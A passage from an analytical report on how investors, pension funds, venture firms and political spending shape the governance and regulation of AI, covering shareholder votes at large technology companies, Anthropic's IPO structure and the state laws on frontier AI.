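It works badly for measures that don't reduce the danger, however large the danger is. If a watermark has no effect on biological weapons, *r* is zero and the watermark saves no lives from them. Jones describes at length how bad the disaster would be but says little about how much his proposals would reduce the danger.

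The argument could also justify blocking beneficial things if anyone can supply the odds. Someone could claim, without evidence, that a new vaccine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing half of humanity. That is an average of 4,000 deaths, enough to block a vaccine that would save 3,000 people. To avoid this, a government needs at least a plausible account of how the disaster would happen. The case of AI-assisted biological attacks meets that standard better than a bare percentage does, but a plausible account doesn't establish whether the odds are one in ten or one in ten thousand.

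A harder problem is that containing AI might also lead to ruin. Jones acknowledged that, in the extreme case, Chinese dominance of AI could threaten humanity. Someone who fears that most can use his argument to demand a faster American build-out, much as Aschenbrenner did. Slowing down could also delay medicines or the outbreak detection that Batalis described. A government therefore has to compare these dangers, which requires some idea of the odds after all.

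Jones's own investments show the limits of the comparison with trading. In May 2026 he was buying AI shares even though he expected the boom to end in a "breathtaking" correction within a year or two, according to IBTimes UK's *Paul Tudor Jones Warns of a 'Breathtaking' Market Crash*. That can be good risk management, because he can limit the size of his bet and sell when he gets nervous. A country can't sell its exposure to a pandemic, and if it alone stops building AI, it is still exposed to AI built elsewhere.

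## Pension funds and index managers: pressure through ownership

Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the big index managers can't sell their AI shares as easily as Jones can, because they own a piece of almost every listed company. They can instead try to change how companies behave through votes, meetings and public statements, which is known as stewardship. Such investors should in theory want AI risks controlled even when that costs AI companies money, but they mostly ask about privacy, bias and board oversight, and the largest American managers have rarely voted even for proposals on those topics.

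### Why a diversified investor should want restraint

A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that when one company harms others, the investor's own portfolio loses value. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs the Norwegian fund, fits the description about as well as any investor. It owns shares in about 7,200 companies, ThePrint reported, and in 2024 it held 1.5% of the world's listed shares, according to Cyprus Mail (2024).

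Suppose an AI company can save $1 billion by releasing a model without thorough security tests, and criminals then use the model to do $5 billion of damage to banks, airlines and shops. A founder whose whole fortune is in the AI company profits. But an investor that owns 1.5% of every company involved gains $15 million on the AI company and loses $75 million on the others, so it would be $60 million better off if the AI company had paid for the tests.

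More generally, the investor's wealth changes by

*a* × *G* − *b* × *D*

where *G* is what the AI company gains by taking the risk, *D* is the damage to other companies, and *a* and *b* are the fractions of each that the investor owns. For the founder, *b* is close to zero, so *D* hardly matters. An investor that owns the same fraction of everything wants the AI company to hold back whenever *D* is larger than *G*.

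Lost jobs can work the same way. A retailer that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages, but if thousands of employers do this at once, their former employees have less to spend at every company in the portfolio.

The theory has some well-known gaps. *D* includes only harm that lowers the value of the investor's holdings, so it leaves out a breach of privacy that costs no company any money. An investor also can't lose more than everything it owns, however many people a disaster kills. Finally, there is a free-rider problem, because an investor with 1.5% of the market pays the whole cost of its own campaign and collects 1.5% of the benefit. Each large investor would therefore rather that another one ran the campaign.

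Index managers have an even weaker incentive, because the shares belong to their clients. If a campaign makes the clients' holdings $1 billion more valuable, a manager that charges 0.05% a year earns an extra $500,000 annually. It can easily lose more than that by annoying a client. In March 2024, a Texas fund that supports the state's public schools withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock over its climate policies. At the same 0.05% fee, managing that money would bring in $4.25 million a year.

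### What they ask of AI companies

NBIM published its expectations on AI in August 2023. Tangen, the fund's chief executive, and Smith Ihenacho, its head of governance, say in the document that a long-term, diversified investor would benefit from "comprehensive and cohesive regulation of AI". This is close to pure universal-owner reasoning, and they apply it to governments as well as companies. They want clear safety standards and certainty about who is liable when AI does harm, and they note that many experts favour an international oversight body.

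NBIM wants companies to have boards that take responsibility for AI, to explain clearly how models were trained and tested, and to have regular independent audits. It asks for additional controls on systems that could pose "particularly severe risks" to people or society. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho also warn of "severe and uncharted risks". They then name discrimination, misinformation, manipulation, and threats to privacy, security and personal freedom, but do not mention catastrophic risk.

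LGIM, the asset management arm of the British insurer Legal & General, set out its own expectations in a report that October (LGIM, 2023). It wants each company to make a named director or committee accountable for AI, train the board at least once a year, and tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system. Companies should also identify high-risk systems and consult outside groups about them. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief by the American shareholder campaign group Majority Action, reproduces these requests next to NBIM's. The requests cover product safety and human rights, but not catastrophe. Legal & General says it discussed AI with Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in 2024.

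BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have published much less. Majority Action found in February 2026 that none of the 25 largest American asset managers mentioned AI in its voting policy. BlackRock's general position is that it votes for its clients' long-term financial interests and does not act collectively with other shareholders, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Global Voting Spotlight*. Vanguard and State Street also say they vote to protect the long-term value of clients' investments. In principle, an AI company works against those interests if it harms the rest of a client's portfolio, but none of the three has made that argument in its voting policy.

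Some pension funds have gone further. Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, tells companies that AI may bring discrimination, misinformation, higher emissions and job losses. It will consider voting against the responsible director if a company has weak controls and does "egregious" social harm. In a report on AI, Railpen (2026) also warns that portfolios depend on a small number of technology and cloud providers, a concern closer to Bridgewater's about financial stability. An earlier Railpen report covered only short- and medium-term dangers because so little was known about the long-term ones, although the fund will be paying pensions for decades.

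In the United States, the voting policies of San Francisco's and Vermont's public pension funds say that they may vote against directors if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. Such votes might make a careless board more careful after a data leak, but they are not much use against an irreversible accident. The California State Teachers' Retirement System prefers to question companies first, and in 2025 it talked to executives at 18 companies about how AI would affect their workers.

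### The votes at four technology companies

Shareholders can also put a proposal on the ballot at a company's annual meeting. Most AI proposals ask the board for a report, and boards usually oppose them. The table lists some of the main proposals at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, none of which passed.

| Meeting | What the proposal was for | In favour | In favour, without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
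| Amazon, 2024 | A board committee on AI and human rights | 10% | 11% |
| Meta, 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 17% | 54% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% | 46% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Formal oversight of AI by the audit committee | 7% | 19% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on where AI training data comes from | 36% | 36% |
| Amazon, 2025 | A report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 20.1% | – |
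| Meta, 2025 | A report on the use of outside data in AI | 9.9% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on oversight of AI data | 13.4% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on its human rights checks | 26.3% | – |
| Amazon, 2026 | A report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 18.4% | – |
| Meta, 2026 | A report on the use of outside data in AI | 10.2% | – |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on oversight of AI data | 12.2% | about 38% |
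| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on misinformation from AI | 9.3% | about 29% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal oversight of AI by the audit committee | 3.7% | about 12% |

The 2024 figures come from *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), a study for the research firm Morningstar that covers 15 AI proposals at American companies. The later figures come from Microsoft's official results, Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings.

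BlackRock voted for one of the 15 proposals, which called for an assessment of how Alphabet's AI-driven advertising affects human rights. State Street and Vanguard voted for none. On average, the 20 American managers in the study supported 30% of the proposals and the 15 European ones supported 77%. NBIM supported between 40% and 60%, which put it among the least supportive European managers. When BlackRock explained a vote against a proposal, it usually wrote that the company already had suitable policies or disclosed enough. None of the managers that gave reasons argued that AI was unimportant to investors.

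Those votes mattered most at Microsoft, where every share carries one vote. The three big index managers hold roughly a fifth of its shares but cast close to 30% of the votes counted, because many other shareholders don't vote. On a typical proposal in December 2025, Microsoft counted about 5.1 billion votes for and against, out of some 7.4 billion shares. If all three managers had switched sides in December 2024, support for the proposed report on training data would have risen from 36% to about 65%, enough to pass.

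Support has fallen since. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received average support of 7.6% in 2026, down from 9.8% in 2025, according to Glass Lewis. Glass Lewis puts the 2024 average at 21.4%, but the six votes that Stewart and Meng list for the three companies that year average 14%. By either figure, support has dropped by about half or more in two years.

None of these proposals was about a catastrophe. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Hong, 2025) lists subjects ranging from water use and targeted advertising to child safety, surveillance and weapons development. The list does not include losing control of an AI system or an AI system helping someone start a pandemic. One likely reason is who writes the proposals. At Alphabet in 2026, religious, labour-linked and other values-based investors filed six of the ten, and conservative campaign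 groups filed the other four. The best-supported AI proposal, on data, came from one of the conservative groups, the National Legal and Policy Center.

Shareholders have come closest to addressing the gravest dangers of AI in proposals about its use by armies and police. In June 2026 more than 40 investors, with $1.15 trillion under management, backed a request that Alphabet report on how governments might misuse its products for surveillance and targeting. Nolan (2026) reported in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that NBIM supported the request against the board's advice. It received 6% of the vote, or an estimated 18.5% excluding insiders' votes.

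Half a year earlier, NBIM had sided with Microsoft in a similar vote at the company, according to Skjeseth's *Norway* (2025). The proposal came from shareholders who wanted to know whether Microsoft's human rights checks worked, after reports that the Israeli military had used its products for mass surveillance. They have filed it again for a shareholder vote on 8 December 2026. The filers now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

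### Founders' votes and new federal rules

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders can defeat any proposal by themselves. Alphabet has a class of shares with ten votes each, and insiders hold almost all of them. These shares make up 6.9% of the total but carry 58.9% of the votes. The shares Alphabet gives its employees carry no votes. At Meta, the founder controls 60.8% of the votes.

Stewart and Meng estimated that 54% of Meta's independent shareholders wanted the 2024 report on misinformation, which the company was free to refuse. Outside shareholders would like to abolish unequal voting rights. In 2026 a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote received 31% of the vote. Support among the other shares was about 96% if all the ten-vote shares were voted against it, but this is an estimate because Alphabet doesn't publish results by type of share.

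Federal regulators have also made proposals harder to bring. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 14a-8, an American company must put a shareholder's proposal on its ballot if the proposal meets certain conditions. Someone who has held $2,000 of shares for three years can file one. A company that wanted to leave a proposal out used to ask the SEC's staff whether they would object.

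In February 2025 the SEC made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals. Shareholders voted on 430 proposals that season, down from 579 the season before, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments and Important Trends*. That November the SEC's staff stopped reviewing most companies' requests to exclude proposals. These changes made it easier for Amazon to keep proposals off the ballot. Four of the twelve proposals it tried to exclude in 2025 reached the ballot, compared with none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026.

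The SEC has since proposed to abolish the rule. Shareholder proposals would then depend on state law and each company's own rules. Microsoft has promised to keep accepting them through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). It made the promise in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). Conservative groups use the rule too, so its supporters don't all belong to one political camp.

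Private conversations have become riskier too. Also in February 2025, SEC staff warned that a large investor may have to disclose much more if it pressures a company, for example by threatening to vote against directors who don't adopt a policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what they could still say.

Majority Action reported that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have dropped the advisory firms that recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings and now use internal AI systems instead. The group warned that a system trained on past votes and ordinary financial measures may miss harm that spreads from one company to the rest of a portfolio.

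### How little control Anthropic's shareholders would have

Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, describes a structure that would give ordinary shareholders less power than Alphabet's have. According to Fortune's account of the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a company they own.

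Suppose NBIM bought 1.5% of Anthropic, and a controlling bloc held 50.1% of the votes. If the other shares split the remaining 49.9% equally, NBIM would have about 0.75% of the votes. Even if it persuaded every shareholder outside the bloc to support a safety audit, the bloc could defeat the proposal by 50.1% to 49.9%.

The founders don't need to own much of the company to keep this power. Each of the seven has a roughly equal, fairly modest stake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without giving up the vote. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

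A universal owner, meaning an investor with shares in thousands of companies, might like parts of Anthropic's governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with the "long-term benefit of humanity" (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to serve a purpose rather than to make anyone richer (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). If Anthropic's directors held back a dangerous model, the company would lose sales, but a universal owner would avoid the damage to its other holdings. A board that answered only to Anthropic's shareholders might have released the model.

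But shareholders could not force that choice, so they would have to trust the trustees and the founders to make it. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026, before the public filing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could still dissolve the trust. In the October filing, the trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. Index funds will have little choice but to buy the shares once Anthropic joins the indexes they follow.

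### The same theory, tried on climate change

Investors have already tried to act as universal owners on climate change. An oil company's emissions can damage the farms, insurers and coastal property in the same portfolio, so the theory applies in much the same way.

Climate Action 100+ began in December 2017 with 225 investors managing more than $26 trillion. They divided the world's largest emitters among themselves, met the companies' executives, and asked the companies to cut emissions and report their progress. BlackRock and State Street joined in 2020, and by 2023 the group had about 700 members managing $68 trillion. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative started in December 2020 with 30 firms, which promised to cut the emissions linked to their portfolios to net zero by 2050. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street joined the following spring.

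The large American managers then began to leave. Vanguard quit the net zero initiative in December 2022. In February 2024 State Street and JPMorgan's asset manager left Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. BlackRock left the net zero initiative in January 2025, and within days the initiative suspended its activities. That October it announced a relaunch without the requirement that members aim for net zero by 2050.

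In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street under antitrust law. The states allege that the three managers used their stakes in competing coal companies to get them to produce less coal, raising the price of coal and the managers' own profits. The managers deny this. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission backed the states' legal arguments in May 2025. That August, Judge Jeremy Kernodle dismissed a few claims but let most of the case proceed, finding the allegations plausible without deciding whether they were true.

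The suit exposes a central problem in universal-owner theory. When a whole industry does harm, a shareholder with stakes in all its companies should want them all to produce less. But if competitors cut output together at a common shareholder's request, they may look very much like a cartel, even if the shareholder only wanted cleaner air.

There is some evidence that large index holders reduced companies' emissions before they retreated. Azar, Duro, Kadach and Ormazabal (2021), in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, followed companies in major share indexes from 2005 to 2018. Where BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned more of a company, its emissions tended to be lower in later years. The link grew stronger towards the end of the period, when the three firms were speaking publicly about climate change. The firms also concentrated their meetings on large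 emitters in which they had big stakes. These findings are consistent with shareholder pressure lowering emissions, but governments and customers were pressing many of the same companies, and their influence is hard to separate from that of the shareholders.

A campaign by New York City's pension funds is a better test. In 2014 the funds asked 75 companies to let shareholders nominate directors, and they chose 33 of them because of their carbon emissions. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2021) compares the factories of targeted companies with those of similar companies, before and after the campaign. The targeted companies cut toxic pollution and greenhouse gases more, and they spent more on equipment to do so. The pension funds made a specific demand, so the finding may not apply to the general conversations that index managers hold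 with companies.

*Decarbonizing Institutional Investor Portfolios* (Atta-Darkua and colleagues, 2023) found that investors that joined climate initiatives reduced the emissions linked to their portfolios, but mainly by moving money into cleaner companies. Selling a coal company's shares to another fund does not in itself reduce how much coal the company burns.

Voting records also show a retreat. Average support for environmental and social proposals in the United States fell from 18.8% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026). The three big index managers now support fewer than one in ten such proposals at large and mid-sized companies, Morningstar found. NBIM supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 the year before, IPE (2026) reported. A Norwegian environmental group studied 23 important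 votes at 12 oil and gas producers and concluded that the fund was not living up to its own net zero goal, according to ESG News' *Norway Wealth Fund Faces NGO Scrutiny Over Climate Voting Record*.

### What defenders of the big investors reply

Defenders of the big investors argue that votes are a poor measure of influence because investors do much of their work with companies in private. In its own research, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) found that companies it had talked to about climate seemed more likely to set net zero targets than those it hadn't. But NBIM may choose to talk to the companies that are most ready to change, and companies that set targets don't necessarily cut emissions. In a survey, 72% of companies said contact with shareholders added value, but few companies would tell one of their largest shareholders that its meetings were useless.

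There is slight evidence that pressure on AI works in a similar way. In 2024 a proposal to give Alphabet's audit committee formal responsibility for AI won only 7% of the shareholder vote. In October 2025 Alphabet created a separate board committee for risk and compliance, which met once that year. In 2026 the company cited the new committee as a reason to reject the same proposal. The board may have been responding to the shareholders, though it had plenty of other reasons to pay more attention to risk.

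Defenders also blame falling support on weak proposals, and some have certainly been weak. A plan for a council of workers to advise Amazon on AI received 0.001% of the vote in 2026. However, quality can't easily explain why support for a report on AI data at Microsoft fell from 36% to 13% in a year, since the two requests were very similar. Microsoft may have disclosed more in the meantime, but shareholders were also becoming less willing to oppose management on almost every environmental and social subject.

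Exxon Mobil is the best example of how big fund managers can overrule a powerful company when they choose to. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02% of the shares, won three seats on the oil company's board because BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street backed some of its candidates. It is less clear what the new directors achieved. In 2023 Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion.

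### What carries over to AI

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so investors can find and meet with them more easily than with polluters. But Exxon's shareholders were able to replace directors because each share had one vote. The same coalition could not replace any director at Alphabet or Meta against the founders' wishes, and it would have no vote at a private lab in which it owned no shares.

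Restraint would also cost diversified investors much more in AI than in energy. Energy companies make up less than 5% of the S&P 500, whereas AI-related firms made up close to half of it by October 2026, so *G* in the theory is now very large. An index investor should still want to prevent a disaster that would destroy more value than the AI companies gain, but it has good reason to oppose broad limits that reduce their profits and do little for safety. The universal owner's interest is therefore in stopping specific dangerous practices, such as releasing a model before testing whether it can help make a virus.

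Shareholders would find such practices harder to monitor than emissions. A power station's carbon dioxide can be measured in tonnes and compared from year to year, but shareholders can't tell from a lab's annual report whether it has avoided a catastrophe through care or luck. Independent tests would help, and NBIM already asks companies for independent checks, though its guidance doesn't specify any test for catastrophic risk.

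An investor can fairly safely ask one company to explain its safety tests. But if BlackRock asked Google, Microsoft and Meta to jointly delay their next models, it could be accused of restricting the supply of computing power, as Texas accuses it of doing with coal. American antitrust law generally protects investors who jointly ask the government for a rule, even if the rule would limit competition. The safety standards and liability rules that NBIM has favoured since 2023 would also bind Anthropic's founders, whatever share of the vote they held.

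## Investors who oppose new AI rules

NBIM wants standards that bind every AI company, but many venture capital investors fear them. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture firm also known as a16z, argues that such standards can protect large AI companies from start-ups like the ones it invests in. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have each given $25 million to a campaign against strict AI rules. Venture firms earn most when they sell start-ups at high prices, so they have a reason to dislike anything that slows growth, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

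### What they want instead

a16z's policy staff sum up the firm's position as "Regulate use, not development." Under this approach, if a thief clones a woman's voice and uses it to empty her parents' bank account, the law should punish the thief, but it shouldn't make the company that built the voice model apply for a licence before releasing it.

a16z accepts some new rules. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* calls the choice between innovation and safety a false one, and asks Congress for a single framework that protects both families and competition. In a paper on Congress and the states, a16z says Congress should make the laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models. States would keep their ordinary powers against fraud and other harmful conduct.

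The ten-year moratorium on state AI rules that Jones opposed in 2025 went much further, because it would have put no federal rules in their place. Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded the data company Palantir, supported it. In *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, he described the choice as between a patchwork of state rules and "a coherent national standard", but the moratorium contained no such standard. Someone who calls for "one national rulebook" may therefore want a light federal law or no AI law at all.

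### The state laws at issue

Three state laws are central to the dispute. They target the largest developers of frontier models and mostly require them to publish and report what they do.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
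| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it tests for catastrophic dangers and what it will do if it finds one. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits of these companies, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

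New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she insisted on a milder version, closer to California's law.

### Would the laws crush start-ups?

Andreessen borrows his explanation of who wants regulation from the economist Bruce Yandle. In Yandle's example, Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competitors. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen describes people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and AI executives who would profit from a licensing system as the bootleggers. a16z likewise argues that safety advocates often help entrench "the incumbents already in power".

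The economic reasoning is sound, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's money. If every AI company had to spend $2 million a year on lawyers and paperwork, a start-up with $10 million in the bank would spend a fifth of its cash in the first year. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same cost would be 0.004% of revenue.

The effect of Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, on apps is probably the best evidence for the argument. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half.

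But the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' data, however small. The full requirements of California's AI law apply only to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's law uses the same revenue threshold.

The computing threshold alone exempts most start-ups. An Nvidia H100 chip can do very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second when training a model, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs around $140 million. As newer chips lower the cost, more companies will exceed the computing threshold, but the revenue threshold will still exempt the smaller ones from most of the duties. In California, a company that exceeds only the computing threshold has lighter obligations, such as publishing a report with each new model.

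OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta almost certainly pass both tests, but a ten-person company that builds a medical chatbot on one of their models does not. a16z's claim about start-ups is therefore weak when applied to these laws.

The argument is stronger for laws that cover how businesses use AI. In 2024, Colorado passed a law to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, with no revenue threshold for developers comparable to the one in SB 53. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect. A small company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had much more to fear from it than from SB 53.

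Estimated compliance costs also vary greatly with the type of law. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda, Arroyo, Fanni and colleagues, 2021) estimates that, under the draft European AI law, a company making high-risk AI would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the necessary quality controls and about €71,000 a year to maintain them. That could be a serious burden for a start-up with €1 million in revenue.

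The state laws on frontier models require different work, so those figures don't apply directly. Suppose that obeying all three takes 20 full-time staff at $500,000 each and a $5 million audit, for a total of $15 million a year. That is 3% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue, and 0.03% for one with $50 billion. The cost falls more heavily on the smaller company, as a16z says it would, but even that company is already very large.

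The extra cost may be lower still, because many labs were already doing some of the work. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. One was Mistral, a French start-up that a16z has invested in.

### Fifty states, fifty rulebooks

Much of a16z's case also rests on the number of state bills. The firm counted more than 1,000 AI proposals in a single year's legislative sessions and warned that the costs would "fall hardest on startups". An engineer who spends a month adapting a product for Illinois has less time to improve it.

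However, most bills never become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures that states adopted in 2025, on subjects as different as fake images and government purchasing, so few companies would have to follow all of them.

Complying with similar laws in all fifty states would also cost a company little more than complying with the strictest one. For example, a lab that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, will usually meet California's 15-day deadline as well. Compliance becomes much harder if states use different definitions or contradict each other, for example if one requires a company to keep records of chatbot conversations and another requires it to delete them.

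a16z argues too that some state laws may violate the US Constitution, which gives Congress power over trade between states. The Supreme Court has left states a good deal of room, though. In 2023 it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the farms were in other states.

### Existing law, delay and China

Andreessen points out that most of the terrible things people might do with AI are already crimes. Hacking a hospital is illegal whether the hacker writes the code or asks a model for it. Police and regulators can enforce those laws now, without predicting how AI will develop.

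Supporters of regulation reply that criminal law mostly acts after the harm is done. A prison sentence doesn't help the victims of a pandemic, and no lab could pay for the damage. An AI agent might also do harm that nobody asked for, and then there may be no criminal to punish. Criminal law also doesn't require a company to tell the government about a dangerous test result. The reporting duties in the three state laws therefore fill a gap, although a rule against using AI for fraud would add little to existing law.

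Andreessen made the most emotional argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that slowing AI down "will cost lives" because people would have to wait longer for cures it could lead to. If AI helped scientists find a treatment that saved 100,000 people a year, a rule that delayed the treatment by six months would lead to 50,000 more deaths. That is more than the 40,000 lives that Jones's talks with China would save on average if the odds of disaster were 0.1%, a hundredth of the AI developers' 10%.

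Andreessen and Jones draw opposite lessons from the history of nuclear energy. Jones admires how quickly America put atomic energy under government control, while Andreessen thinks the fear that held back nuclear power was a disastrous mistake. Both can be partly right, because strict control may have kept bomb material safe but also left countries more dependent on coal.

The risk of delay is a strong argument against a licensing system or a long pause, but a much weaker one against SB 53, which lets a lab release a model without waiting for approval. An audit might take up some of the lab's researchers' time, but publishing a safety framework seems unlikely to delay a cancer drug by six months.

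Andreessen's greatest fear is that "China wins global AI dominance". In February 2025, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, told Marketplace (2025) that the United States was at a "Sputnik moment". He meant a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957. Perault said the country couldn't have a national strategy if companies had to follow different laws in different states.

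China also regulates AI. Since August 2023 it has required companies to assess the security of public chatbots and register them with the government, mainly to control political content. DeepSeek caught up under those rules, so regulation alone doesn't stop a country's AI industry from competing. California's law may even help American labs compete in one respect, because it makes the largest ones explain how they protect unreleased models from theft. But the fear of falling behind is reasonable when it concerns a strict limit on American data centres or model size.

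### Who pays for Leading the Future

The campaign's main organisation is Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future works through Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A third committee, Building the Future, joined in October 2026 to support candidates who favour data centres.

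Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million that the main committee had raised by the end of March 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. Ron Conway, who founded the investment firm SV Angel, gave $500,000. Brockman's support is hard to reconcile with the bootlegger theory, since the president of one of the largest AI companies is paying to fight rules that supposedly protect it.

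The organisation gives a larger figure, saying that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported. That total includes money raised by non-profit groups, which don't have to name their donors, so outsiders can't easily check it.

By the end of the campaign, the network had spent $37.6 million for or against candidates in 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Half the money supported Republicans, and 28% supported Democrats. Nearly all the rest, $8.2 million, paid for attacks on Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act.

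Brockman had lost enthusiasm by the autumn. He told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

### The money on the other side

Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, also has a committee for each party. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, run them. Transformer found that Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic committee, had spent $18.5 million on elections by 1 December 2026. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* puts the Republican committee's spending at $7.9 million.

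Most of that money came through a non-profit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to disclose its donors either. By the end of June, it said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given it $20 million. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that Anthropic employees also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

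*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the money Anthropic gave it on elections. This condition has limited effect, because when one donor pays for a group's research and advertising on policy, the group can spend more of its other donations on candidates. Critics also make the bootlegger charge against Anthropic, accusing it of promoting rules that would help its business.

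### What the money bought

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The table shows some of the main contests.

| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
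| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost |
| Illinois's 2nd District, Democratic primary | $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | – | Jackson lost |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Flint lost |
| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
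| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

The New York primary in June was the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that an early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have punished Bores for a law it disliked, but the nomination didn't go to an opponent of such laws. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) it was "still pretty early" to call any of the strategies a success or failure.

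Of the 26 candidates the network had supported whose primaries were over, 25 had won, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But a group can raise its success rate by giving money to candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the AI and cryptocurrency groups' money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

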